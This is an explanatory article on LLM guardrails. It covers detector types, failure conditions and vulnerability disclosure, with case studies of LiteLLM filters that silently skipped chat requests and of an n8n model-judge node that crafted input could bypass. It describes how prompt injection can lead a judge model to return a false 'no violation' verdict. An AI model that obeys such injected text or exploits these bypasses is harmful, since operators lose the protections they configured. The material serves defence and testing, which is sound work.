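# How LLM guardrails are bypassed and how software projects fix them

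## How guardrails work and how their flaws are reported

A guardrail is a software check outside a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It blocks, changes or flags text going into or coming out of the model. A bank might use one to keep card numbers out of a model run by another company, and a shop might use one to stop its support bot from discussing politics. Most guardrails are ordinary software, with version numbers, bug reports and fixes. A bypass happens when text that a guardrail should have stopped gets past it, whether because of a deliberate attack or a programming fault.

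Guardrails are separate from a model's own refusals, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers train most commercial models to decline certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To correct a bad answer, the developer has to train the model again, which only makes it less likely to repeat the answer. A guardrail has code that a maintainer can read and patch, which is why its failures appear in bug trackers and vulnerability catalogues. Some guardrails also contain a trained model, which is just as hard to correct. Refusals and guardrails work independently, so the model may still refuse a message that gets past a guardrail, and a bypass does not necessarily lead to harm.

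### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support chat about a late order. The application combines the question with the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions to the model. Before the model receives this text, an input check examines the customer's message. It can let the message through, reject it, or alter it, for example by masking an email address. The model then writes an answer, and an output check examines it in the same way before the application shows it to the customer. Some applications send the answer in pieces while the model is still writing, which complicates the output check.

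Real applications add steps between input and output. *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, describes five stages: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. During retrieval, the software looks up passages in a knowledge base, such as the shop's returns policy, and can filter them before they enter the prompt. The dialog stage steers the conversation along paths that the developer wrote in advance. During execution, the model can call tools, which are functions that do things such as cancel the order. Checks at this stage control which tools may run and with what inputs. Checks on input and output are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

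A developer can attach a guardrail inside the application, through a library such as NeMo Guardrails, or at a gateway, a server that passes requests from many applications to the companies that run the models. In both cases, the software calls the guardrail at set points in a request, called hooks. *Guardrails*, a manual page for the open-source gateway LiteLLM, lists four: before the model call, alongside it, after it, and in a logging mode that scans a record of the finished exchange.

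The middle steps matter because of prompt injection, in which a model treats text as instructions although the application supplied it as data. An email, a web page or the result of a tool call can contain a sentence phrased as an order, and the model may follow it. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* defines prompt injection more loosely, as user input that alters the model's intended behaviour, which includes attacks by the customer.

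On August 4, 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, named prompt injection the top risk to LLM applications for the third year in a row. It did so despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking is based on what practitioners consider the main danger, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

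### Three kinds of detector

The part of a guardrail that checks text is called the detector. Every detector makes the customer wait longer, and every detector produces some false positives, where it flags harmless text, and some false negatives, where it passes text it should have flagged.

The simplest detector is a list of words or patterns. *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide from the business software company Red Hat, includes a starter configuration that blocks any message containing words such as "password" or "secret", or anything shaped like a US Social Security number. This matching needs no language model and is almost instant, and its errors are easy to predict. The guardrail blocks the guide's own test sentence, "Here is my password for the system", although it contains no password. It would also block a customer who wrote that she had forgotten her password. The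 same configuration runs Presidio, an open-source tool that finds personal data by combining patterns with a trained recogniser of names, and it blocks the sentence "My name is John Smith". That would make no sense in a support chat, so a developer there would mask names or leave them off the list of data types to block.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. It returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the guardrail acts. These classifiers can be fast. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), one running on a chip designed for neural networks took about 22 milliseconds per text. It wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless texts and missed 6 of 369 harmful ones, while a baseline of about the same speed wrongly flagged 85 of the 238. Because the classifier's false-positive rate is based on only one error, the result is statistically compatible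 with a true rate of a little over 2%.

The same experiment suggests where false positives come from. The researchers kept the sensitive words in a text fixed and varied the phrasing that marks it as an innocent question. A model not trained for the task still rated the risk above 0.88, while the trained classifier gave the innocent questions 0.003 and the attacks 0.992. Without the right training, a classifier can behave much like a word list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of three published guard models, similarly found that their verdicts correlated with those of a plain blocklist.

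The audit also measured how far the guard models agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60. Meta's Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Kappa doesn't measure which model was right, and the right answer depends partly on whose definition of harm the training data reflects. But swapping one guard model for another changes what the application blocks.

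Larger classifiers take longer, especially those that write out their reasoning before reaching a verdict. GuardReasoner, a model of this type with 8 billion parameters, took 792 milliseconds per verdict in the tests reported in *RealGuard* (2026). The paper's own model is the same size but keeps its reasoning in internal states instead of written text, and it took 57 milliseconds. It also had a higher F1 score on user requests, 82.82 out of 100 compared with 80.98. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts caught.

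The third option is a model judge, a language model given written instructions. Red Hat supplies a template that contains a company's policy, the user's message and a yes-or-no question about whether to block the message. A developer can change the rules by editing a sentence, and the judge can consider context, which a word list cannot. Each check requires an extra model call, which adds delay and fees. The judge may be the same model that answers the customer or a smaller, cheaper one, though Red Hat warns that smaller models may be less accurate on complex content. Because the text being checked becomes part of the judge's prompt, prompt injection can work on the judge too.

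OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a model judge that looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. It reports a test with models from 2025 on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, took a median of 1.5 seconds per check. GPT-5 took a median of 7.4 seconds, and one in twenty of its checks took more than 12 seconds.

When OpenAI set the default judge to catch 90% of the attacks in the test, 96.8% of its flags were right. But half of the test consisted of attacks, which are much rarer in real traffic. The two figures imply a false alarm on about 3% of harmless conversations (0.9 × 0.032 ÷ 0.968). If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the judge would catch nine attacks in 10,000 conversations and raise roughly 300 false alarms. At a setting that catches 95% of attacks, only half of the flags were right,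 which in this test is no better than flagging everything.

The larger GPT-4.1 scored almost perfectly. However, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to write the harmless conversations, while the attacks came from public collections, so the judges may have detected differences in style as much as in intent.

### Four conditions for a guardrail to work

A good detector is only part of what a guardrail needs. Four conditions have to hold:

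1. The guardrail runs.
2. It reads the same text as the model.
3. It judges that text correctly.
4. Its verdict takes effect before the harm happens.

This sorting is the reference's own, not an industry standard, and the later sections read each case by it.

A guardrail does not always run on every request and answer. A NeMo Guardrails configuration that contains no rails, NVIDIA's word for guardrails, will essentially forward requests to the model. In LiteLLM, a guardrail covers every request only if the operator turns on a setting for this; otherwise someone has to select it, for instance by naming it in the request. Another setting restricts a guardrail to either streamed or non-streamed answers, which leaves the other kind unscanned. Guardrails can also miss steps in applications built from several agents, which are programs in which a model chooses its own next steps and calls tools.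 OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. What passes between agents in the middle needs separate checks.

A guardrail can also start and then crash. As of November 2025, OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library described the default as a "fail-safe" mode, in which a request continues as though a check had found nothing if that check cannot execute, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist. Security engineers call this failing open. The library also offers the option of failing closed, which stops the request. Failing open keeps the chat running during an outage in the checker, but it also means that a typing error in a model's name can switch off the protection without anyone noticing.

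Even a guardrail that runs may check less text than the model receives. LiteLLM lets operators exclude system messages from the scan, and separately the results of tool calls, while the model still receives both. Operators may want the first exclusion because some desktop programs send a long system prompt with every request, and a strict attack filter can block that prompt even when the user's own words are harmless. Excluding tool results is riskier, because they can contain prompt injections. OpenAI's jailbreak check covers at most the last ten turns of a conversation unless the developer changes the limit, and the model may well receive more.

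Some developers run the check and the model call as separate requests. Red Hat suggests this for applications that need their messages to arrive intact, because the combined NeMo Guardrails service may modify, drop or overwrite parts of them. The developer must then make sure both requests contain the same text and the application acts on the check's result.

Most people picture a wrong judgement when they hear of a bypass, and wrong judgements are the hardest failures to treat as bugs. A classifier that misses 1.6% of harmful texts is performing as its developers measured it, and a maintainer cannot patch an error rate the way they would patch a missing function call.

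Many frameworks can run the input check in parallel with the model call so that the customer waits less. LiteLLM then holds the answer back until the check finishes, but its page on one such integration, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, warns that a failed check does not cancel the call. The operator still pays for an answer that nobody will see, and a model that can cancel orders may have cancelled one before the check finishes. OpenAI therefore advises developers to finish the check first when starting the main agent is too costly or risky, and to use parallel checks when speed matters more. It also offers a pause in which a person approves or rejects a sensitive action. LiteLLM's logging mode records problems but, by design, does not block anything.

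### From a flaw to a public record

A developer who finds that a guardrail has not been running on some of her requests can open an issue in the project's issue tracker, which anyone can usually read and answer. She can also report the flaw privately, by writing to the address in the project's security policy or, if the maintainers have enabled it, by using a private form on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Her choice depends largely on whether she considers the flaw an ordinary bug or a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone could exploit to defeat a protection the software is supposed to give. Whether a guardrail flaw counts as a vulnerability is often a matter of opinion.

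Developers usually submit a fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before a maintainer merges it. After the merge, users are protected only once the maintainers publish a release containing the fix and users install it.

If the maintainers regard the flaw as a vulnerability, they can publish a security advisory. It describes the problem, lists the affected versions and the first safe one, and often credits the person who found it. GitHub gives each advisory on its site an identifier beginning with GHSA. Maintainers can publish an advisory for their own project without outside approval.

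A CVE number identifies a flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE launched in 1999 so that everyone could refer to a flaw by the same name. Only a CVE Numbering Authority may assign a number. These authorities include software companies, national cyber security agencies and some open-source projects, and each covers a defined range of products. Most maintainers and the people who discover flaws can only request a number. GitHub is an authority, so a maintainer can request one while drafting an advisory, and GitHub's staff decide whether the flaw qualifies. If no authority covers the product, the request goes to an authority of last resort, such as MITRE. The catalogues have gaps because a flaw can have an advisory but no CVE record, or only an issue number.

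Advisories and CVE records also commonly carry two other labels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the type of mistake behind a flaw. For example, CWE-693 covers the failure of a protection mechanism, and CWE-1427, a newer entry, covers software that fails to neutralise outside input before building it into a prompt. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage they can do by reading data (confidentiality), altering it (integrity) or knocking the system out (availability).

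Version 3.1 of the system gives a score of 5.3, which counts as medium, to a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account, special conditions or another person's help, and that only lets the attacker alter data to a limited degree. The score is the sum of an impact term, 6.42 × 0.22 (about 1.41), and an exploitability term, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 (about 3.89), rounded up to one decimal place. If the scorer judges the damage to integrity high instead of low, 0.22 becomes 0.56 and the score rises to 7.5, which counts as high.

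That single judgement is hard to make for a guardrail bypass. A chatbot that gives out dangerous advice has not obviously leaked, altered or disabled anything, and CVSS has no separate measure for harmful text, so two competent people can score the same bypass quite differently.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainers prepare a fix, and the two sides agree on a date for publishing the details, ideally once users can install the safe version. Many finders set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that maintainers who are slow or unwilling to act cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The timing is a tradeoff, because publishing sooner gives attackers a head start on users who have not upgraded, while waiting longer leaves those users relying on a protection that does not work. A public issue reveals the flaw to maintainers and attackers at the same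 time. A public pull request can also reveal it, because anyone who reads the changed lines can work out what was wrong with the old ones. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a fix in a private copy of the code for this reason.

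## LiteLLM: guardrails that were configured but did not run

BerriAI develops LiteLLM as open-source software and also sells an Enterprise edition. Because many applications share one gateway, an operator can set up a guardrail once for all of them, but one fault in the gateway can also disable it for all of them. The faults described here are in the code around the detector, so a better detector would not have helped.

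### How LiteLLM decides whether a guardrail runs

LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes two ways to write a guardrail. The simpler way needs only one function. LiteLLM extracts the text from a request or an answer and passes it to the function, which returns the text unchanged, returns an altered version, or raises an error to block the call.

The other way is to write a separate function for each hook, which gives the developer more control. LiteLLM warns that the developer then has to handle every type of call, and it lists eight types, including chat, image generation and audio transcription. The gateway therefore passes some of these hooks a label for the type of call, so that a hook that can only read chat messages can skip image requests.

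A correctly written hook runs only if the operator has switched its guardrail on for every request or something selects the guardrail. A client cannot avoid an always-on guardrail by naming a different one or sending an empty list. A request can select a guardrail by name, and in the Enterprise edition an operator can also attach one to an API key or a model. LiteLLM suggests attaching one to a model when a company runs one model on its own machines, uses another hosted by an outside provider, and only needs to keep personal data away from the provider's model.

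LiteLLM stores the names of the selected guardrails in the request's metadata, which the function `should_run_guardrail` uses to decide whether each guardrail applies. A missing name normally means that nobody selected that guardrail, so LiteLLM continues processing the request without an error. It does the same when a bug loses the name.

### Two filters that skipped chat requests

On April 23, 2026, Eric-c reported a fault in two of LiteLLM's older guardrails to VulDB, a vulnerability database that accepts reports from the public (*litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, 2026). The first is a banned-keywords filter, an Enterprise feature that rejects requests containing any word on the operator's list. The second sends text to Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that rates it for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Operators turn on the keyword filter through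 the `callbacks` setting, not through the list that newer guardrails use (LiteLLM, *Enterprise Features*).

By Eric-c's account, both input hooks check the label for the type of call and scan the request only if the label is "completion", LiteLLM's name for a chat request. The gateway passes "acompletion" instead. Python programmers often put an "a" in front of a function's name to mark its asynchronous version, which lets a program handle other requests while it waits for a reply, and LiteLLM's gateway uses that version internally. The condition in the hooks is therefore never true:

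```
# In the gateway, for an ordinary chat request
call_type = "acompletion"
run_input_hooks(request, call_type)

# In each of the two hooks
if call_type == "completion":
    scan(request)      # reject the request if the scan finds something
return                 # otherwise: no scan and no error
```

An employee who types a banned word by accident gets it through as easily as someone who knows about the fault. The operator has little reason to suspect a problem, because the configuration file lists the banned words and the gateway starts normally. The debug log could also mislead the operator. In a copy of LiteLLM's source code from April 2025, the Azure hook writes a line to the log as soon as it starts, before it checks the label, so the log would show the hook starting on requests that it never scanned.

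In the 2025 code, the Azure hook does test for "completion", as Eric-c describes. But LiteLLM's gateway code from the same month also converted "acompletion" to "completion" for the input hooks, so the hook received the value it tested for. This suggests that the filter worked in 2025 and that a later change to the gateway broke it (a regression) by removing or bypassing the conversion. It is unclear which change was responsible.

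The hook had little protection against such a change because it accepted any string as the label and listed the expected values only in a comment, which Python ignores. LiteLLM's documentation page *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* lists six labels for the input hook, including "completion" but not "acompletion". A customer who wrote a private hook from that page could easily have made the same comparison and lost the check too. Correcting the two built-in filters would leave those private hooks broken, but converting the label in the gateway would repair them as well.

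A much earlier LiteLLM fix, *Merge pull request #2945 from ushuz/hotfix*, corrected one of these labels, which the gateway passed to the input hook for image generation.

Eric-c concludes that the fault leaves both filters completely inert. That is probably too strong for the Azure filter. In the 2025 code, its output hook does not check the label, so unless that part changed later, it would still have scanned the model's complete answers. A harmful request would have reached the model, but the filter could still have blocked a harmful reply. The same file contained code for scanning streamed answers as they arrive, but the developers had disabled it.

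Even with the right label, the Azure input hook in that version failed open if the Azure service returned an error, for example during an outage. The hook logged the error and let the request continue.

### What the CVE record contains

VulDB is a CVE Numbering Authority, so it could assign a CVE number without a request from LiteLLM's maintainers. It accepted Eric-c's report 58 days after submission, on June 20, and reserved CVE-2026-12797 the same day. It published the record on June 21.

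VulDB's record, *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), credits Eric-c and notes early contact with the vendor, but mentions no reply from BerriAI. It links only to VulDB's own pages and the reporter's write-up, which demonstrates the flaw, and not to a patch or to a statement from LiteLLM. The public evidence for CVE-2026-12797 therefore comes mostly from one outsider, and a CVE number does not show that the maintainers agreed with that person's account.

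The record's wording is also misleading. It describes an attacker who manipulates the prompt to cause "incorrect authorization", but an ordinary prompt gets through without any manipulation. The record labels the flaw CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) and CWE-285 (improper authorization). Authorization means deciding whether a particular user may do something, such as open a file, whereas the two filters check what a message contains, whoever sent it. CWE-693 (protection mechanism failure) would have been a better label. Someone searching the catalogue under that label for broken guardrails would miss this one.

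Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* describes a flaw that leaves administrators believing their blocklist and content checks are active when no input validation is running. According to Red Hat, the flaw does not let an attacker run code or extract data.

### Four scores for one flaw

The flaw has four different severity scores under the two current versions of CVSS. The highest, 6.3, is VulDB's score under version 3.1. VulDB assumes the attacker needs an account on the gateway and can do limited damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The three limited impacts combine to 1 − 0.78³, or about 0.525, which makes the impact term 6.42 × 0.525, or about 3.37. The exploitability term is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. The two terms add up to about 6.21, which CVSS rounds up to 6.3.

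Red Hat uses the same version and agrees about how easy the flaw is to exploit, but it counts only limited damage to integrity. This lowers the impact term to about 1.41, and the total of 4.25 rounds up to 4.3. Red Hat calls this score preliminary.

VulDB also scored the flaw 5.3 under version 4.0, which uses a different method. OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, repeats every value in that version 4.0 assessment but shows a score of 2.1. The difference probably comes from the last value, which records that someone has published a demonstration but that no attacks are known. VulDB's 5.3 is a base score, which ignores this value. Including it lowers the score, because version 4.0 otherwise scores a flaw as if attackers were already using it.

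| Score | Source | CVSS version | Damage counted | Counts the lack of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | VulDB | 3.1 | Limited, to confidentiality, integrity and availability | No |
| 5.3 | VulDB | 4.0 | Limited, to confidentiality, integrity and availability | No |
| 4.3 | Red Hat | 3.1 | Limited, to integrity only | No |
| 2.1 | OSV | 4.0 | Limited, to confidentiality, integrity and availability | Probably |

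The only real disagreement is between VulDB and Red Hat, over how an operator is harmed when the filter does not run. Red Hat's rating fits a company that uses the list to ban swear words. Another company might use it to stop employees from sending the code names of secret projects to an outside provider. For that company, the fault does expose confidential information, and VulDB's rating is easier to defend. The availability rating is hard to justify in either case, since skipping a scan does not slow or stop the gateway. CVSS uses a single rating for every installation, but the harm here depends almost entirely on what the operator put on the list.

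The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment to the CVE record on June 22. It judged the technical impact partial and the attack not automatable. It is surprising that CISA considered the attack not automatable when the filter skips every chat request, but the reason may be that an attacker needs an account.

### Which versions have the flaw

It is unclear whether LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, or in which version. The CVE record doesn't link to a patch. Red Hat's bug tracker entry, *CVE-2026-12797 litellm* (2026), still had the status "NEW" and an empty fixed-version field when it last changed on June 23.

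PT Security's *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) recommends updating to version 1.82.6 or later. That may only be a guess from the affected range, which ends at 1.82.5. The range could end there because 1.82.6 contains a fix, or only because the reporter did not look at later versions. PT Security also proposes restricting access to the hook function as a temporary workaround. This makes no sense for this flaw, because the function is the filter itself, and the gateway calls it rather than users.

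The lower limit is just as uncertain. The CVE record lists six affected versions, 1.82.0 to 1.82.5, but its description covers everything "up to 1.82.5". OSV's automatic import used the broader reading and marked hundreds of releases as affected, going back to v0.1.387 and including tags named "test" and "latest". If the 2025 gateway did convert the label, many of those releases had a working filter. A company that scans its software against OSV would get a warning for any of the marked releases, but no reliable indication of which version to install instead.

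An operator who depends on either filter can test whether it runs by sending an ordinary chat request that the gateway should reject. The request can contain a harmless invented word that the operator has added to the banned list, or a mild test text that Azure should flag. The operator could also move to a newer guardrail, such as the one introduced in LiteLLM's *v1.79.3-stable*, which blocks keywords without an external service. But the newer guardrails depend on the list of selected names in the request's metadata, and that list has also caused faults.

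### A repair that covered only one path

LiteLLM has separate code paths for the check before the model call, the check on a complete answer and the check on a streamed answer. When an operator attaches a guardrail to a model, the gateway must copy the guardrail's name from the model's settings into the request's metadata. Otherwise, `should_run_guardrail` skips the guardrail.

Pull request 18895 repaired this only for the check before the call. As michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, explained, the path for streamed answers copied the name as well, but the path for complete answers did not. In outline, the code worked like this:

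```
# Before the model call, after pull request 18895
selected = request.guardrails + model.guardrails

# After the call, streamed answer
selected = request.guardrails + model.guardrails

# After the call, complete answer
selected = request.guardrails        # the model's guardrails are missing

# On every path
if guardrail.name in selected:
    run(guardrail)
```

Suppose an operator attaches an output check to a hosted model to keep card numbers out of its answers. The check works when a developer tries it in a chat window, where answers are usually streamed word by word. But when a batch job sends ten thousand requests to the same model and waits for each complete answer, LiteLLM scans none of the answers. This is odd, because streamed answers are usually harder to check.

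michelligabriele's repair, pull request 23774, adds the missing step. A maintainer merged it on March 18, 2026, and LiteLLM's list of changes for v1.83.3-stable includes it. An operator with output checks attached to particular models should therefore run that version or a later one.

Incomplete fixes like 18895 are common in software with several similar paths. A developer reproduces the reported symptom and corrects the line responsible, but nothing in that process makes anyone check the other paths. Adding the missing step to each path as complaints arrive works until someone adds a new path without it. It is safer to assemble the list of guardrails once, before the paths divide.

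Work on this feature continued after pull request 23774. CodSpeed, a performance-testing service, lists a later pull request, 29654, titled *fix(proxy): merge model-level guardrails before pre_call_hook*. The title suggests that the input check still missed some guardrails attached to models, even though 18895 was supposed to have fixed that check.

LiteLLM later fixed what was presumably the opposite fault, a check that ran more than once. Pull request 30543, included in LiteLLM's *v1.89.3*, makes the input hook run once for guardrails attached to a model. A duplicate check is much less dangerous than a missing one, but it adds delay, and the operator may pay an outside detector twice for the same text. LiteLLM also added the fix to an older release series, in *v1.87.4*, for users who were not ready to move to the newer one.

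### Output labelled as input

Pull request 26144 addressed a case in which the guardrail ran but LiteLLM mislabeled the text it sent. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, includes a guardrail service that other software can call. Each call contains the text and a label, INPUT for what the user wrote or OUTPUT for what the model wrote. LiteLLM sent model output with the INPUT label.

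The label matters because an operator can set different rules for input and output. A bank might let customers type their own account numbers into a chat but forbid the model from repeating them. If the gateway labels the model's answer as input, Bedrock applies the lenient rule and lets the number through. The guardrail checks the right text and returns a verdict in time, but the verdict is wrong, so only the third of the four conditions fails. The cause is an error in the gateway's code, which a maintainer can patch. This kind of fault is harder to notice than a skipped check because the logs show that the guardrail ran and returned a verdict.

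It is unclear whether the maintainers merged pull request 26144. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation now describes the check on streamed answers as an OUTPUT scan, which is the correct behaviour. This is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because documentation describes how software is meant to work.

It is also unclear whether LiteLLM published a security advisory for either pull request. The list of changes for v1.83.3-stable puts 23774 between a documentation addition and a fix for duplicate log entries, and the pull request's title describes a malfunction without mentioning security. Yet its effect on operators is much the same as that of CVE-2026-12797, since in both cases a check they had configured did not run and the gateway reported no error. The evidence for 23774 is also better, because a maintainer accepted the diagnosis and a known release contains the fix. Anyone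 who counts guardrail failures only from advisories could easily miss it.

### Regression tests for guardrails

A regression test is a short program that recreates the conditions of a past failure and reports an error if the failure happens again. Developers usually run all of a project's tests automatically when someone proposes a change.

The most obvious test for the keyword filter would call the hook directly with a banned word and the label "completion", then check that the hook blocks the request. This test would have missed the fault because it supplies the label that the gateway no longer sends. LiteLLM's advice for custom guardrails has a similar limitation. To check whether a guardrail is running, LiteLLM suggests that developers who use the single-function method query it directly through a separate address, which shows that the detector works but not that customers' requests reach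 it.

A useful test has to start the gateway with the guardrail switched on, send an ordinary chat request containing a harmless word that the guardrail bans, and check that the gateway rejects it. It should also send the same request without the word and check that it gets an answer, because otherwise a gateway that rejected everything would pass. LiteLLM lets the tester include a ready-made answer in the request, so the gateway does not have to call a model and the test costs nothing. To test an output check, the tester can put the banned word in that answer.

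One such test is enough for the mismatched label, but guardrails attached to models need a test for each combination of settings. An operator can select a guardrail in at least four ways: for every request, by naming it in the request, through an API key or through a model. The guardrail can run before, alongside or after the call, and the client can ask for a streamed or a complete answer. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations for chat requests alone. The fault behind pull request 23774 affected only one of them, a guardrail selected through the model that runs after the call on a complete answer. Common testing tools can generate all the tests from one template, so writing them takes little more work than writing one test. If the developers had added these tests with pull request 18895, they would have found the remaining gap before merging the first repair.

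In each cell of the grid, the test can replace the real detector with a stand-in that records every call it receives. Requiring exactly one scan per request catches both skipped guardrails and duplicate runs like those addressed in pull request 30543. The stand-in is essential for the Bedrock fault because it can check the label itself. A test that only checked whether the gateway blocked a bad answer could pass despite the wrong label, since the input rules might block the same text.

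Tests only cover the combinations that someone thought of, so the hook should also handle labels that it does not recognise:

```
if call_type in CHAT_LABELS:             # includes "acompletion"
    scan(request)
elif call_type in LABELS_TO_SKIP:        # types the developer chose to leave out
    return
else:
    stop_with_error("unknown call type")
```

If the original hooks had worked this way, the first chat request with an unfamiliar label would have produced an error, and someone would have investigated. But a harmless renaming inside the gateway could then stop all chat traffic. Operators who cannot accept that risk could log a prominent warning instead, which only helps if someone reads it.

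LiteLLM runs an operator's own hooks only if its configuration points to a particular kind of Python object. Older versions accepted the wrong kind and served traffic without running the hooks, logging a message or raising an error. Newer versions refuse to load such a configuration and name the faulty entry. Since v1.111.0, the gateway has also rejected an unknown guardrail name when someone adds it to an API key or a team, which catches spelling mistakes. It checks only new names, though, so a key can keep the name of a guardrail that someone has since deleted.

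Operators can also check live traffic for missing guardrails. LiteLLM's responses can include a header that lists the guardrails it applied. For answers that are not streamed, a client can also request a fuller record, which is an empty list if no guardrails ran. Both the header and the record may miss a fault like CVE-2026-12797, in which the gateway called the hooks but they returned without scanning anything. A more dependable method is to send a harmless banned word through the live gateway every few minutes and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

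## n8n: a guardrail that asks a language model for its verdict

n8n is a platform for automating office work. A user builds a workflow by connecting nodes, each of which performs one step, such as receiving a chat message, asking a language model for an answer or updating a customer record. The Guardrails node, which arrived in version 1.119 according to C# Corner's *New Guardrails Node Release Ensures Your AI Stays on Track*, checks text on its way from one step to the next. On February 26, 2026, n8n published a security advisory for this node, GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w. LiteLLM's filters had skipped the scan altogether. n8n's node ran, but a user could write a message that got past its default instructions.

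### How a model judge reaches its verdict

According to n8n's documentation, the node's main mode sends any text that breaks a rule to a separate "Fail" branch of the workflow, and the operator decides what happens there. A second mode replaces items such as card numbers with placeholders. Several of the checks only look for keywords, patterns or web addresses. The checks for jailbreaks, sexual content and off-topic messages, and any check that an operator describes in plain words, use a chat model to judge the text. The operator has to connect this model to the node.

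NVIDIA publishes a very short fact-checking prompt, which the judge model answers with yes or no. Only the labels "evidence" and "hypothesis" separate the prompt's instructions from the retrieved passages and the chatbot's answer.

n8n's judges return a more detailed verdict. A system message tells the model to write it as JSON, a common format for structured data, and to follow a schema, which is a description of the fields the reply must contain. In outline, a judge of this kind works as follows, though n8n's own code may differ:

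```
prompt  = policy + required_form + text_to_check
reply   = judge_model(prompt)
verdict = read_as_json(reply)      # a yes/no flag and a confidence

if verdict does not fit the schema:
    block
elif verdict.flag and verdict.confidence >= threshold:
    block
else:
    pass
```

The judge writes its confidence, a number from 0 to 1, as it writes any other text, so a confidence of 0.8 does not mean that it is right in 80% of such cases. n8n's explanation of the threshold is confusing because it calls a higher threshold stricter but defines the threshold as the confidence the judge needs to flag a jailbreak attempt. By that definition, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lets through every message that the judge flags with a confidence between the two.

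This design leaves the judge open to prompt injection. Suppose a shop's workflow checks messages for attempts to obtain refunds that the shop does not owe. A customer sends such a message and adds instructions to the judge, worded as though the shop had written them. The judge should treat those instructions as further evidence of an attack. If it follows them instead, it returns a correctly formatted verdict of "no violation", the workflow continues, and the log records a check that found nothing.

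Databases once had a similar problem, when programs pasted users' input into commands. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. A trained classifier such as Meta's Prompt Guard has no written instructions for a message to override, but altered text can mislead it in other ways.

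### What n8n fixed

OSV's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w* (2026), describes the impact in one sentence, which states that an end user of a workflow with the Guardrail node "could craft an input that bypasses the default guardrail instructions". The remedy is to upgrade to version 2.10.0 or later. The advisory lists every earlier version as affected, even though versions before 1.119 did not have the node.

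n8n had released version 2.10.0 three days earlier, on February 23, as a pre-release. GitLab's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* (2026) links the advisory to one code change in that version, commit 8d0251d. In its release notes, n8n (2026) described this commit as "Improve Guardrails validation", one of more than 50 bug fixes, and did not mention security. An operator who read the notes that day had no reason to hurry. Quiet wording can buy users time to upgrade, but the changed code was already public.

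Neither the advisory nor the release notes explain how the bypass worked or what n8n changed in the judge's prompt. The only detailed explanation comes from a third party, CVE Reports, whose *n8n Guardrail Bypass* (2026) attributes the bypass to weak delimiters (the markers that separate the user's text from the instructions) and a schema check that accepted too much. This is plausible, since n8n's judges return JSON and n8n's title for the commit mentions validation. But it is unconfirmed, and other details in the account are unreliable. It gives the commit a different title from n8n's, and it gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5, which appears in neither the advisory nor the CVE record. It also reports that a demonstration of the attack exists, but Cybersecurity Help's *Protection Mechanism Failure in n8n* (2026) found no public exploit two months later.

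If CVE Reports is right about the cause, n8n could have strengthened the judge in several places. The simplest change is to add an instruction to assess everything between the markers and obey none of it. Models often follow such an instruction, but it is only another sentence in the prompt, and the user's text can contradict it.

If a guardrail always marks the user's text with the same common symbols, a message can contain them too, and the model may misread where the text ends. This can happen by accident when a customer pastes in a formatted document. The software can avoid the problem by generating a random marker for each request or by removing the marker from the user's text. Either method makes the boundaries clear, but the model can still follow an instruction inside the text.

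A stricter schema check rejects any reply from the model that has missing fields, extra fields or values of the wrong type. A looser check might accept a verdict with no yes/no flag and treat the missing flag as "no". Even the stricter check cannot detect a verdict that is well-formed but wrong.

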